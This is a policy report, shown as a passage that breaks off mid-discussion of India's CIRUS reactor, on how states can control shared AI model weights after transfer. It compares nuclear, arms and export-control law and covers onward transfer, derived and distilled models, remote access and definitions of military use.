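# Controls on Shared AI Knowledge After Transfer: Onward Transfer, Military Use and Theft

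## What is shared, and three ways the sharing can go wrong

Governments that share sensitive technology usually attach conditions that still apply after delivery. A state that sells a reactor or a fighter aircraft asks the buyer to promise not to pass it on without permission, not to put it to forbidden uses, and to guard it. The same concerns now arise for artificial intelligence, where what is shared is often not a physical object. A trained AI model is a computer file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Controls after transfer are the rules that bind a receiving state once it holds such knowledge.

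Suppose a company in State A has trained one of the strongest general models in the world. A agrees to give State B the weights and the methods behind them for use in B's hospitals and electricity grid. Doctors in B use the model to read scans, and the grid operator uses it to forecast demand and search its control software for faults. A is the supplier, the state that shares the knowledge or whose companies share it under its rules. B is the recipient, the state that receives the knowledge and answers for the companies and people who hold it there. State C, a rival of A, is the third party and has no part in the agreement. A faces three risks. A software contractor in B could sell C a copy of the model. B's army could use the model to search for faults in a neighbour's grid. C's hackers could copy the weights from a hospital server.

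*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups states' reasons for sharing under economic development, technological self-determination and geopolitics. On development, it notes that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that AI's gains may be slow to reach them. Self-determination is the wish not to depend on foreign systems that one has no say over. The geopolitical motives are mostly those of the leading AI states, which may want to win partners and markets before a rival does, or to make access conditional on safety rules.

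What is shared depends partly on which motive prevails. If B only wanted better health care, it might need only money or cheap access to a model on A's own computers. A state that wants to build its own AI needs the knowledge itself. In a summary of the same report, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that sharing such knowledge can spread powerful technology with military as well as civilian uses. They add that a leading AI state could exploit the recipient's dependence to influence it. So B has some grounds to suspect that A's conditions are meant for leverage as well as protection.

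### Weights, code, methods and know-how

A should worry about the weights first, because they are so easy to copy. Training a strong model can occupy thousands of chips for months, but the finished file fits on a few ordinary drives and a copy works as well as the original. Even if B swears that it has deleted the file at A's request, neither can show that no other copy survives. Weights lose commercial value as newer models overtake them, but they do not wear out. A model that can find a certain kind of fault in grid software this year can still find it in five years, in every grid whose operator has not repaired it.

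Code, meaning the programs that train and run the model, is just as easy to copy and just as hard to get back. It needs maintenance because it depends on particular chips and on other software that keeps changing. Without A's updates, B's version will fall behind unless B's own engineers are good enough to maintain it.

Training methods and data recipes (which data to use, and in what order and proportions) may be shared without transferring any file. The core of a method can fit in a few pages or a conversation, and B's engineers cannot unlearn it. A method can also stay useful for longer than the weights that came with it, since B can use it to train the next model. It loses its value mainly when others discover or publish it. Such ideas may also be hard to keep secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord about Soviet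 spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concluded that key AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos.

The know-how of skilled staff takes the longest to copy. An experienced engineer can tell early that a training run is going wrong and which remedy to try, and newcomers mostly learn this by working alongside people who already can. A can recall its own engineers, but B's engineers keep what they learned from them and take it wherever they work next. A team that stops training models will lose some of this skill and fall behind the field, though it is hard to estimate how quickly.

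This report treats computer chips as equipment rather than knowledge because a chip is in only one place at a time. An inspector can read its serial number, a customs officer can seize it, and if B sends it back, B no longer has it. Nuclear material is similar, and American law measures it by weight. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that the US Secretary of Energy must consult the Secretary of Defense about protection against theft before approving certain transfers of more than two kilograms of plutonium, or more than five of uranium enriched above 20 percent. Nuclear know-how has no such scale. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) rejects any percentage threshold for technology, and the department's officials instead weigh the facts of each transfer.

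Many scholars respond by looking for something in AI that inspectors can count. In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, the usual candidate is the advanced chip, which is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Some of these scholars concede that the comparison with uranium has limits, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. If C obtains the weights from B, controls on chips can limit how widely C runs the model but cannot take it away.

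### Onward transfer, diversion and theft

Onward transfer means passing the knowledge to a state, company or person that the agreement does not allow to have it. A lawful holder in B chooses to do this, whether it is B's government or the contractor who sells a copy to C. Diversion means that the recipient itself uses the knowledge for a purpose the agreement forbids, as when B's army uses the grid model against a neighbour. B's government does this deliberately. Theft means that someone takes the knowledge without the lawful holder's permission. B's government does not intend this and is harmed by it, much as A is.

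Under these definitions, an employee who secretly copies the weights for C commits theft, because the company that employs him did not agree to it. If the company's directors approve selling the weights to C, the sale is an onward transfer. The definitions cover only the shared knowledge itself, so if the model saves B's hospitals money and B spends the savings on tanks, B has not diverted anything, even if A objects.

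American arms law divides the subject in almost the same way. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, distinguishes violations of purpose, transfer and security in the use of American weapons abroad. A security violation is a failure to keep the weapons secure, which is not quite the same as a theft. A state can promise to take proper care, but it can't guarantee that no thief will ever succeed. B might therefore keep its promise and still lose the weights to a very capable spy service, or break it by leaving a server open that nobody happens to attack.

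The definitions are harder to apply when an official knowingly ignores a transfer. Suppose the contractor in B is selling access to the weights, and someone in B's technology ministry knows and does nothing. The contractor is a lawful holder who chose to pass the knowledge on, so this is an onward transfer, and B has broken its promise whether or not its government wanted the sale. Nuclear agreements already follow this rule. The recipient state guarantees that material "will not be transferred to unauthorized persons" without American consent, with no exception for transfers by private companies. What the official knew still matters for A's response, because B may need better inspectors if its government missed the sale, but may well allow another if it tolerated this one. However, A may see only that a copy of its model is in C, and B has a strong incentive to call that a theft.

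If B puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download, that is an onward transfer, even if B has generous reasons and singles out no particular recipient. It is the widest transfer possible, since nearly everyone who can download the file is outside the agreed group. Export rules also generally exempt information that is already public, so the breach could free later holders from controls that would otherwise have applied to them. The U.S. Department of Energy faces a smaller version of this problem with academic papers on reactors, and it exempts a paper before publication only if the information has proper authorisation for public release. An AI agreement could similarly provide that weights published without A's consent remain under the agreement as far as B is concerned. A would then keep its claim against B, although the weights would still be public.

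### The promises in American nuclear law

The most developed model for these promises is Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which governs significant civil nuclear cooperation with other countries. Congress tightened the Act in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets out nine requirements for such agreements, though the President may exempt an agreement from any of them on security grounds. Five of the nine bear directly on the case of A and B, but only some of those five cover knowledge as well as objects.

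| Promise in Section 123 | What it covers | Does it reach know-how? |
|---|---|---|
| No retransfer without US consent | Material, facilities, material made with them, and Restricted Data | Only Restricted Data |
| No nuclear explosive or other military use | Material, equipment, sensitive nuclear technology, and nuclear material made with any of these | Yes |
| Adequate physical security | Nuclear material, including material made in transferred facilities | No |
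| Right of the US to demand return | Material, equipment, and nuclear material made with them | No |
| Same rules for the products of shared technology | Nuclear material and facilities made with sensitive nuclear technology | Through its products |

In the table, "Restricted Data" is a legal category of information about atomic weapons and the making and use of nuclear material. Officials can remove information from this category by declassifying it. "Sensitive nuclear technology" is non-public information important to plants that could serve a weapons programme, such as uranium enrichment plants.

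The right of return applies if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The clause does not cover knowledge. Whatever the drafters' reasons, this is realistic, because B could hand back a reactor component but not an idea. The last row of the table partly makes up for the omission by applying all nine requirements to an enrichment plant that B builds with American know-how. The closest AI counterpart to that plant would be a derived model, which B makes from the shared model, for instance by training it further.

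The remaining four requirements cover safeguards and the handling of material. Safeguards on transferred items must continue for as long as the recipient holds them, even after the agreement ends. A state without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use nothing supplied by the United States. The recipient needs American approval before it stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and before it reprocesses or enriches the material it received. For weights, the analogue of the rule on reprocessing and enrichment is a duty to ask A before training them further.

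Section 123's consent clause on retransfer does not cover sensitive technology that is not Restricted Data. The separate criteria for export licences in the U.S. Code close this gap by requiring American approval before the recipient passes sensitive nuclear technology to another country.

Kerr and Nikitin explain that nuclear information other than Restricted Data needs no Section 123 agreement. Most unclassified know-how instead falls under a regulation known as Part 810, which is much closer to the AI case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* (2019), "assistance" under Part 810 includes training, skills and working knowledge, and "technical data" can take the form of models, algorithms and computer codes.

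Under Part 810, several parties make promises. When a transfer needs specific approval, the State Department asks the recipient's government for written assurances against proliferation. The American exporter must also have an agreement with the recipient that requires the U.S. Department of Energy's prior written consent for any later transfer. When an American employer seeks specific approval to give a foreign employee access, the employee signs a statement promising not to disclose the technology without the Energy Department's written authorisation, and never to use it, during the job or afterwards, for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose. This statement does more to address the know-how in people's heads than anything in the Section 123 list, but it is hard to enforce once the employee has gone home.

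The requirements are stricter for enrichment know-how. *Grant of specific authorization*, a US federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires written government assurances, security arrangements for the activity, and conditions that do not let the recipient replicate the facility without authorisation. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lists 51 destinations to which American companies may send certain less sensitive nuclear technology without advance approval, provided they report it. The regulation's criminal penalties, up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation and more for an intent to harm the United States, apply to persons under American jurisdiction, so American prosecutors could do little if B's government broke its written assurance.

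### When export controls reach AI

AI has no equivalent of Section 123, so a supplier might rely on its ordinary export controls instead. Most such controls follow lists of military and dual-use items, many of which come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that agree common lists. In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined how far these lists cover algorithms, training data and models, and found that much is open to interpretation.

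An AI model can fall under export controls in two main ways. It can count as controlled software if a control list names it, or if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. It can also count as controlled technology, since the Wassenaar definition of technical data includes models and formulae, but only if the information is "required" for the controlled item to reach its controlled level of performance. A basic learning algorithm will usually fail this test because it has so many other uses. Training data comes closer to passing because people select and label it for a particular goal, and a model trained on images of military vehicles for a targeting system would come closer still. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt.

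Items that are not on a control list can still need a licence under catch-all controls. These apply when the items are destined for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. SIPRI notes that authorities have trouble detecting a transfer even when a rule clearly applies, because it nearly always takes place electronically. They may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

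Export controls would probably not cover the model that A shares with B. It is a general model, neither designed for a weapon nor required for one, and B wants it for hospitals and a grid. Unless B is under an embargo or A has reason to suspect a weapons programme, the common international lists might not require a licence, and without a licence there would be no licence conditions. SIPRI suggests that states add specific AI technologies to the lists and widen their controls on military end use. Until they do, A will have to write the promises it wants into its agreement with B, unless A's national rules go further.

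## Consent before knowledge is passed on

A recipient who promises not to pass knowledge on can usually ask for permission to do so. American arms law has unusually detailed rules for this. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department licenses exports of weapons and of the know-how for making them. Section 123.9 requires written approval before a holder transfers a defence article to "any end user, end use or destination" not stated on the export licence, according to the text reproduced by DTAG (2012), a group of industry advisers to the department. A buyer therefore needs approval even to put the article to a new use at home.

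### The consent clause in arms agreements

Manufacturing know-how usually leaves the United States under a written agreement between companies. According to the State Department's *Guidelines for Preparing Agreements* (2022), the American exporter and every other party, American or foreign, sign the agreement. The department does not sign it, but its regulations require its prior written approval before the agreement can take effect, be amended or be extended.

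The regulations also set some of the agreement's terms. The foreign company may not transfer the technical data it receives, or "any defense article which may be produced or manufactured from such technical data", to another foreign person unless the agreement allows it, an exemption applies or the department approves. The terms that refer to the US government stay binding after the agreement ends.

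An agreement that lets the foreign company manufacture weapons must contain further clauses. The company may normally sell only to the governments of the approved countries and to private firms buying for them under contract. One of the parties must report every sale to the department each year, with the quantity, value and buyer. The manufacturer's sales contracts or invoices must also include a notice that forbids resale without American approval, "either in their original form or after being incorporated into other items".

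Without that last phrase, the ban would cover only loose sensors. A company in B could buy an American night-vision sensor, build it into a drone and sell the drone to C, which could then remove the sensor or simply fly the drone. Export lawyers call this kind of control a "see-through" rule, because officials look past the finished product to the American part inside it. The clause on technical data goes further and covers a drone that B builds from American drawings, even if it contains no American parts.

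For the most sensitive items, the department also requires a separate certificate, the DSP-83, in which the signers promise not to transfer the item or use it for anything else. The American applicant and the foreign party sign it when the agreement relates to classified articles or to "significant military equipment", a category of especially sensitive weapons. If the articles are classified, an official of the foreign government normally has to sign as well or give the same assurance in a diplomatic note, and the department can demand that signature for any other agreement. An AI agreement should probably always include the foreign government's signature, because B's government will still be there to answer for a breach if the contractor responsible goes bankrupt or disappears.

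### How the Commerce Department's rules differ

Most AI technology falls instead under the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations for dual-use items. Whether B needs permission under these regulations depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. B can often re-export an ordinary item to another country without permission, whereas under arms law B needs permission by default.

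The Commerce rules are also more lenient about American parts inside foreign products. A foreign-made product is generally exempt if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to one of a few countries such as Iran or Cuba. This rule works tolerably well for a machine with a parts list but would work badly for a trained model. Suppose A adopted the same rule, the weights it shared were worth $900 million, and B trained them further into a medical model worth $1 billion. A's share would be 90 percent, and B would need permission to pass the model on. If the model's success raised its value to $4 billion, A's share would fall to 22.5 percent and B could pass the model on freely, although the buyer would still receive nearly everything of use in A's weights.

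The Commerce rules are stricter in another respect. Under the department's foreign direct product rules, an item that contains nothing American can still come under American control if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant made with them. A chip from a foreign factory can need an American licence for this reason. The rules cover only listed technologies and products, so they do not apply to every use of American know-how, but for advanced chips they now apply to destinations worldwide.

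### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS applied these tools to weights. The regulation, archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of advanced AI models. The threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. By a rough calculation, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, can do that many in three months. The control covered only closed weights, meaning those the developer has not published.

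Under the rule, if a developer in another country trained a sufficiently large model on advanced chips under American control, the weights came under American control too, even if all the engineers and ideas were local. A note confirmed that this included foreign-made weights that someone had trained further or "quantized", which means storing the numbers less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines.

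BIS softened the licence requirement with an exception for trusted users. A company headquartered in one of a short list of partner countries could receive the weights without a licence, even at a laboratory in another country, as long as the laboratory met certain security standards and was outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. A company headquartered in an unlisted country could not use the exception, even for its office in a listed one. BIS was in effect judging which government could put pressure on the company's head office. This approach seems sensible, because staff can send the weights between offices in minutes.

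Buyers of chips under the same exception had to sign a certificate promising not to re-export the chips outside the trusted group without permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training models above the threshold. BIS also warned cloud companies that a foreign customer who trained such a model on their machines might take the weights home. The companies were supposed to ask about this in advance, and could be accused of aiding a violation if they didn't.

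BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and American allies and partners had protested against the rule. The announcement caused confusion because the rule had moved some older chip controls to a different part of the regulations. Exporters could not tell whether the old requirements for Chinese-owned companies abroad had lapsed too, and BIS had to issue guidance confirming that they still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

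BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it also removed the entry for weights. A state that had planned its AI sector around the trusted list would have spent about eighteen months unsure of its position. B therefore has good reason to want A's consent rules in a signed agreement, which A cannot rewrite alone.

### Permission case by case, in advance, or never

A could decide each of B's requests as it comes. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced this kind of case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, tied to security conditions for the buyer. This approach lets A consider the actual buyer and purpose. But each request takes time and reveals B's plans and partners to A, which B may not want if A's companies are competitors.

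Case-by-case permission can also be very narrow. Under the State Department's guidelines, approval covers only the systems that an agreement specifically identifies, and a phrase like "family of systems" is insufficient. This is tolerable for aircraft because their types change slowly, but B's engineers might update a model every few weeks. If each version needed a new approval, they would either stop improving the model or update it without asking. A should therefore approve a model for a stated purpose and range of abilities, and require a new request only when an update goes beyond them.

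Alternatively, A can consent in advance to transfers within a named group. Arms agreements can do this by listing approved countries. The guidelines require the parties to name each country, rather than just "NATO" or "EU", because membership changes. Commerce has done something similar for approved companies. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that a 2024 programme for foreign data centres let exporters ship chips to an approved centre under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. The host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure.

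Advance consent is fast and lets the recipient plan, but the list can go out of date. In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there too high. A chip supplier that loses confidence in a country can stop the next shipment. If A loses confidence in a country that already has its weights, it can withhold updates, but the country keeps its copies. The list should therefore be shorter for weights than for chips.

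A ban without exceptions is the easiest rule to understand and probably the easiest to check, since any copy outside B is proof that something has gone wrong. It also spares A from offending one friendly state by refusing what it allowed another. But A cannot approve a transfer, even one it supports, until it and B have amended their agreement. If a neighbour of B had an epidemic and needed the hospital model, B might send it without waiting for the amendment.

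These approaches can apply to different parts of the same transfer. A could ban any transfer of the original weights, which can do the most harm if misused, and consent in advance to passing narrow medical models to a few named countries. The recipient would have to request consent for any other transfer.

### Models made from the shared model

B's hospitals will want to train A's model further on their own scans. If B then offers the new model to a hospital in a friendly country, it passes on A's knowledge in altered form. A clause like the one in arms agreements would cover this, since B produced the new model from what A supplied. The Commerce rules are less clear. Officials would first have to find an entry on the control list that fits the model, since the entry for weights has been removed. They would then have to divide the model's value between A and B, which is difficult because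 further training may change billions of numbers slightly, and nobody can identify which part of the file belongs to A.

The simplest workable clause would depend on a model's descent, not its value, as the Diffusion Rule's note on further training did. It would cover every model whose training started from the shared weights or a copy of them, however long B trained it afterwards, and every model into which B has merged them. It would also need an end point, or B's models would stay under A's control for generations. A could agree to release a derived model from the clause once anyone can freely download models of similar ability, since restricting it would then protect very little.

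B should remain free to share whatever it can separate from A's model, such as its own scans and test results. Engineers sometimes save the changes from further training in a small separate file called an adapter, which is of little use without the original model. B could safely give its medical adapter to a hospital that already has A's permission to hold the original. A would want an exception for adapters that remove the model's safeguards, because they would also work on a stolen copy.

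Distillation is harder to cover. Suppose B's grid operator asks the shared model a million questions about software faults, records the answers and trains a small model on them. The new file need not contain any of A's weights. A lawyer could argue that B "produced" it from A's technical data, as the arms clause requires, but a court might not agree. The Commerce Department's product rules apply to listed items, and none of the entries described here clearly fits a model trained on another model's answers. Even the Diffusion Rule might not have covered it, because training such a small model can take far fewer than 10^26 operations.

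An AI clause would have to mention distillation by name and say how much of it counts. It cannot cover every model that has learned from A's model, because B's hospitals will publish reports that the model helped to write, and companies worldwide will train on them. The clause could reasonably cover the deliberate use of more than a stated number of the shared model's answers to reproduce its abilities. B would have to impose the same limit on its own companies and keep records of what they train on, which would help when technical methods fail to detect a derived model. Distillation by outsiders without B's permission is closer to theft, and a consent clause can do little about it.

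### Employees who leave, and ideas that B finds for itself

An engineer from C might join B's grid company, learn A's training method there, and go home after three years. American law mainly regulates the engineer's access to the method. Under an arms agreement, the foreign company needs authorization before showing technical data to an employee who is a citizen of another country. The State Department's guidelines set out how such employees are vetted, with a separate procedure for nationals of the most restricted countries. The Commerce Department similarly treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

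Legal controls are weaker once the engineer has gone home. The obligations in an arms agreement continue after it ends, but they bind the companies that signed it, not the engineer. Under the Part 810 nuclear rules, some foreign employees sign a statement that binds them personally, at least on paper. An AI agreement could likewise require everyone with access to the method to sign such a statement.

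The clause would also have to separate A's secrets from the engineer's general skill. A can fairly forbid the engineer to disclose an unpublished data recipe or the settings that made a training run succeed, but not to use the general skill in training models that they gained on the job, and no court in C would enforce a ban on using that skill. Excluding all foreigners from the work would be simpler, but many countries forbid employers to discriminate by nationality, and B may not have enough engineers of its own. B would probably do better to restrict the full method to a small team and let most staff, whatever their nationality, see only the part they need.

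B's researchers may arrive at one of A's methods independently. Consent clauses in arms law apply to data that the United States exported, so they do not cover an idea that B found for itself. US trade secret law also permits independent discovery. The foreign direct product rules can still apply, because they depend on the tools the maker used, not on where the idea came from. Under the Diffusion Rule, B would have needed an American licence or an exception to export a large closed model that it invented itself, if it had trained the model on controlled chips.

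The main difficulty for A and B is proving where an idea came from. A will suspect that any team that has seen its method has borrowed from it, perhaps without realising, and B will fear that A can claim whatever B invents next. They could reduce this problem before the transfer if A listed its secret methods in a dated document and B recorded what it already knew. To keep its own secrets from A, B could hand over only a cryptographic hash of its research notes, which is a short digital fingerprint that matches those exact files and reveals nothing useful about them. If a dispute arose, B could show the notes to a neutral expert, who would check them against the hash.

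The clause could then exempt from consent any method that B can show it had before the transfer, that a team without access to A's material developed later, or that someone else has published. For a team that did have access, B would have to produce dated records of how the team developed the method. This would be hard for researchers who do not keep tidy notes, and A would end up controlling some methods that they discovered independently. A should keep this rule for the few methods that matter most. For minor improvements, it should accept that B will sometimes pass on methods derived from A's material without consent.

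### Customers who rent the model

A company in C that rents the shared model from a data centre in B sends questions and gets answers, but never receives the weights. American export law long treated this as harmless. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export under its rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software on an American server, so long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

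That position looked much less secure by the summer of 2026. In June the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that a more stable system is needed. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, describes the controls as unprecedented.

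The US government has not published the framework it now uses for new models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If A were the United States, B might not be able to find out whether A's companies had permission to share the model in the first place.

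A clause that mentioned only weights would let B's data centre serve anyone. The customer in C could use the model to search for faults in a foreign grid, or collect enough answers to distil it. An AI agreement should therefore require separate consent for remote service to foreigners. B would have to identify its customers and their owners, refuse those from C, limit how many answers each customer can collect, and keep logs. If A doubted that B could do this, it could allow B to serve only users in B.

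### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS now has a consent rule for remote customers, but it covers computing power, not models. For years a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also covers local subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

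BIS decides what counts as significant by the chips' "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The limit is 12 million units, or roughly 750 H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that BIS adds together data centres networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked buildings.

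Like an arms consent clause, the rule continues to apply after the original export. If a data centre buys its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point, even if they took no part in the export. The exemption for products with little American content does not apply, so chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered. Centres that were already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or face "future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

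BIS also puts pressure on governments by saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system. This would cover the official in B who knows about a forbidden service and does nothing. It would be more awkward in an agreement between A and B, because B would want a say in whether it had tolerated evasion.

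Disputes about the rule are likely. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and data centre operators that relied on the old cloud opinions have reason to agree. The public can comment until January 2027, so details such as the threshold may change.

The rule's main weakness for A is that it measures the quantity of computing power. Training a large model takes a lot of it, so the limit should make it much harder for a company in C to train one abroad. But a user who wants to find one serious fault in a grid's control software may need only a few good answers from a strong model, which take very little computing power. A chip rule also cannot recover weights that have already leaked. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help once weights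 are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Should A have a veto over B's own improvements?

Suppose B's doctors spend two years labelling scans, and the shared model becomes the best in the world at detecting tuberculosis. A neighbouring country asks for it. If the consent clause also covers models derived from the one A shared, B must ask A, and A might refuse because one of its companies sells a rival product there. B's government could reasonably object that it now needs foreign permission to give away the work of its own doctors. Technological self-determination was one of B's main reasons for wanting the weights, and the clause reduces it.

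American practice partly supports the objection. Under the State Department's guidelines, applicants should not refer to any other country's laws in an arms agreement, because the agreement's purpose is to apply American law. The obligations survive the agreement, and the supplier alone decides what counts as a good reason to refuse. The Diffusion Rule, which allies unsurprisingly protested, would have gone further by claiming control over large closed models that were not derived from American weights, solely because of the chips used to train them.

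A replies that B cannot give away its doctors' work without also giving away A's model. The tuberculosis model may still be able to find faults in a grid, and the neighbour could fully restore its other abilities with more training. B also agreed to the condition. Without it, A might have offered only hosted access, and B could have shared nothing.

I find A's reply convincing for models that B trained from the shared weights, because A's and B's contributions to those models are inseparable. It is much weaker for a distilled model that can do only one harmless thing, and weaker still for a model whose only link to A is the chips. The argument from B's agreement also depends on how much choice B had. If only two or three states can supply such a model and all demand the same veto, B's consent does not show that the terms are fair.

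A could keep the protection it needs with a narrower veto. The agreement could let A refuse only on security grounds and require it to give written reasons, which a joint panel could review so that A did not use the veto to protect its own sales. It could also set a deadline for A's answer. B would want silence to count as consent, but A could not undo a transfer that went ahead because its officials missed the deadline. Under a safer rule, overdue requests would go to ministers on both sides, and B could share a restricted version through its own servers while it waited.

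## Forbidden military uses and freed resources

B could keep the model to itself and still use it in ways that A wanted to prevent. Suppliers usually guard against this by asking recipients to promise only peaceful or civilian use. Such a promise depends on what counts as military use, which is hard to define for a general model because an army and a hospital can run the same file.

### What counts as military use

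B might use the shared model in any of five ways. Its artillery units could use it to pick targets. Its intelligence officers could sort satellite photographs and intercepted messages. Its supply corps could plan deliveries of fuel and spare parts. An army computer unit could search the army's networks for faults before an enemy finds them. A university with an army grant could use it to study wound infections. Almost everyone would call the targeting military, but many people would hesitate to say the same of the wound study.

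| Possible rule | What it forbids | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No use in weapons | Targeting | Intelligence analysis that ends in a list of targets |
| No use in military operations | Targeting, intelligence, logistics | Fault-finding for defence that also serves for attack |
| No use by the armed forces | Everything except the university study | Civilian spy agencies, contractors and universities that work for the army |
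| No use that the armed forces carry out or pay for | All five | Civilian spy agencies, and civil research that the army later adopts |

The rule against weapons use is the easiest for B to accept, but intelligence analysis and targeting are hard to separate. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that armed forces treat intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance as one class of work. They describe how AI systems such as Lavender used error-prone personal data to find targets in Gaza. Those systems were not general models, but companies were already offering general models for similar work. One defence contractor advertised a product that writes targeting reports from public sources. A rule that covered only weapons would let B's army use the model to write such reports, provided an officer fired the weapon.

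Cyber defence causes a different problem. If B's army and a neighbour's grid run the same control software, a fault that the model finds in one is a fault in both. The army can repair its own copy and keep the knowledge for an attack on the grid. A could not tell from the question or the answer whether B had repair or attack in mind.

A rule based on who uses the model is simpler to apply because nobody has to guess at motives. But it forbids some harmless uses, such as an army hospital using the model to read scans, and B could avoid it by giving the work to a contractor. Adding a rule based on who pays for the work would prevent that, but it would also forbid the wound study.

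Some evidence favours simple rules. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that complete bans on a weapon have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow it in some circumstances. They also think a ban on all military AI would be unworkable because the technology has so many uses. However, they note that the United States and the Soviet Union managed quite complicated limits on missiles, partly because only two parties had to agree and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime. An agreement between A and B would have the same advantages, so it could probably work with a few exceptions.

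A workable definition of military use would cover any use by the armed forces or intelligence services, or by anyone working on their orders or with their money. The agreement would then list exceptions, such as medical care, disaster relief and research that the university publishes in full. Cyber defence should not be an exception. B's civilian cyber agency could instead search widely used software for faults and publish the repairs, which the army could install like everyone else.

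A and B would have to write this definition themselves because international law does not provide one. SIPRI points out that treaties clearly define when states must refuse exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For other military and security uses of AI, years of discussion have produced no shared norm on what counts as misuse. The Geneva Conventions and the Arms Trade Treaty set general duties to prevent grave violations, but neither specifies which AI uses are too dangerous to supply. If the agreement prohibited only "misuse" and B's army used the model to draw up target lists, B could answer that many armies do the same.

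SIPRI reported in 2026 that states and arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software, data and technology for military systems. Khlaaf and her co-authors had already described AI companies working with armed forces to train general models further on military data. B's army could do the same with A's weights, and the definition should also cover the resulting derived model.

### Conditions on the item and on the programme

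A can attach two kinds of condition to what it shares. An item condition is a rule about the transferred knowledge. For example, B's army may not use A's model or any model derived from it. A programme condition is a rule about what B may do, whether or not it uses anything from A. For example, B may not build weapons that choose their own targets.

Item conditions are easier to justify than programme conditions. A is lending something and setting terms for its use, as a car owner might, and B remains free to run its army with its own models or another supplier's. A programme condition restricts decisions that B would normally consider its own, so B will want more in return. Nuclear suppliers began with item conditions and later moved to programme conditions, mainly because of what India did with a Canadian reactor.

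### A reactor for "peaceful purposes"

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as part of the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, India provided the site, local labour and local materials. Canada paid the external costs of designing and making the reactor and supervising its installation, sent experts, and trained Indian staff. The United States agreed the same year to supply heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The reactor was named CIRUS after the countries involved. Like other reactors, it turned some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be extracted and used in a bomb.

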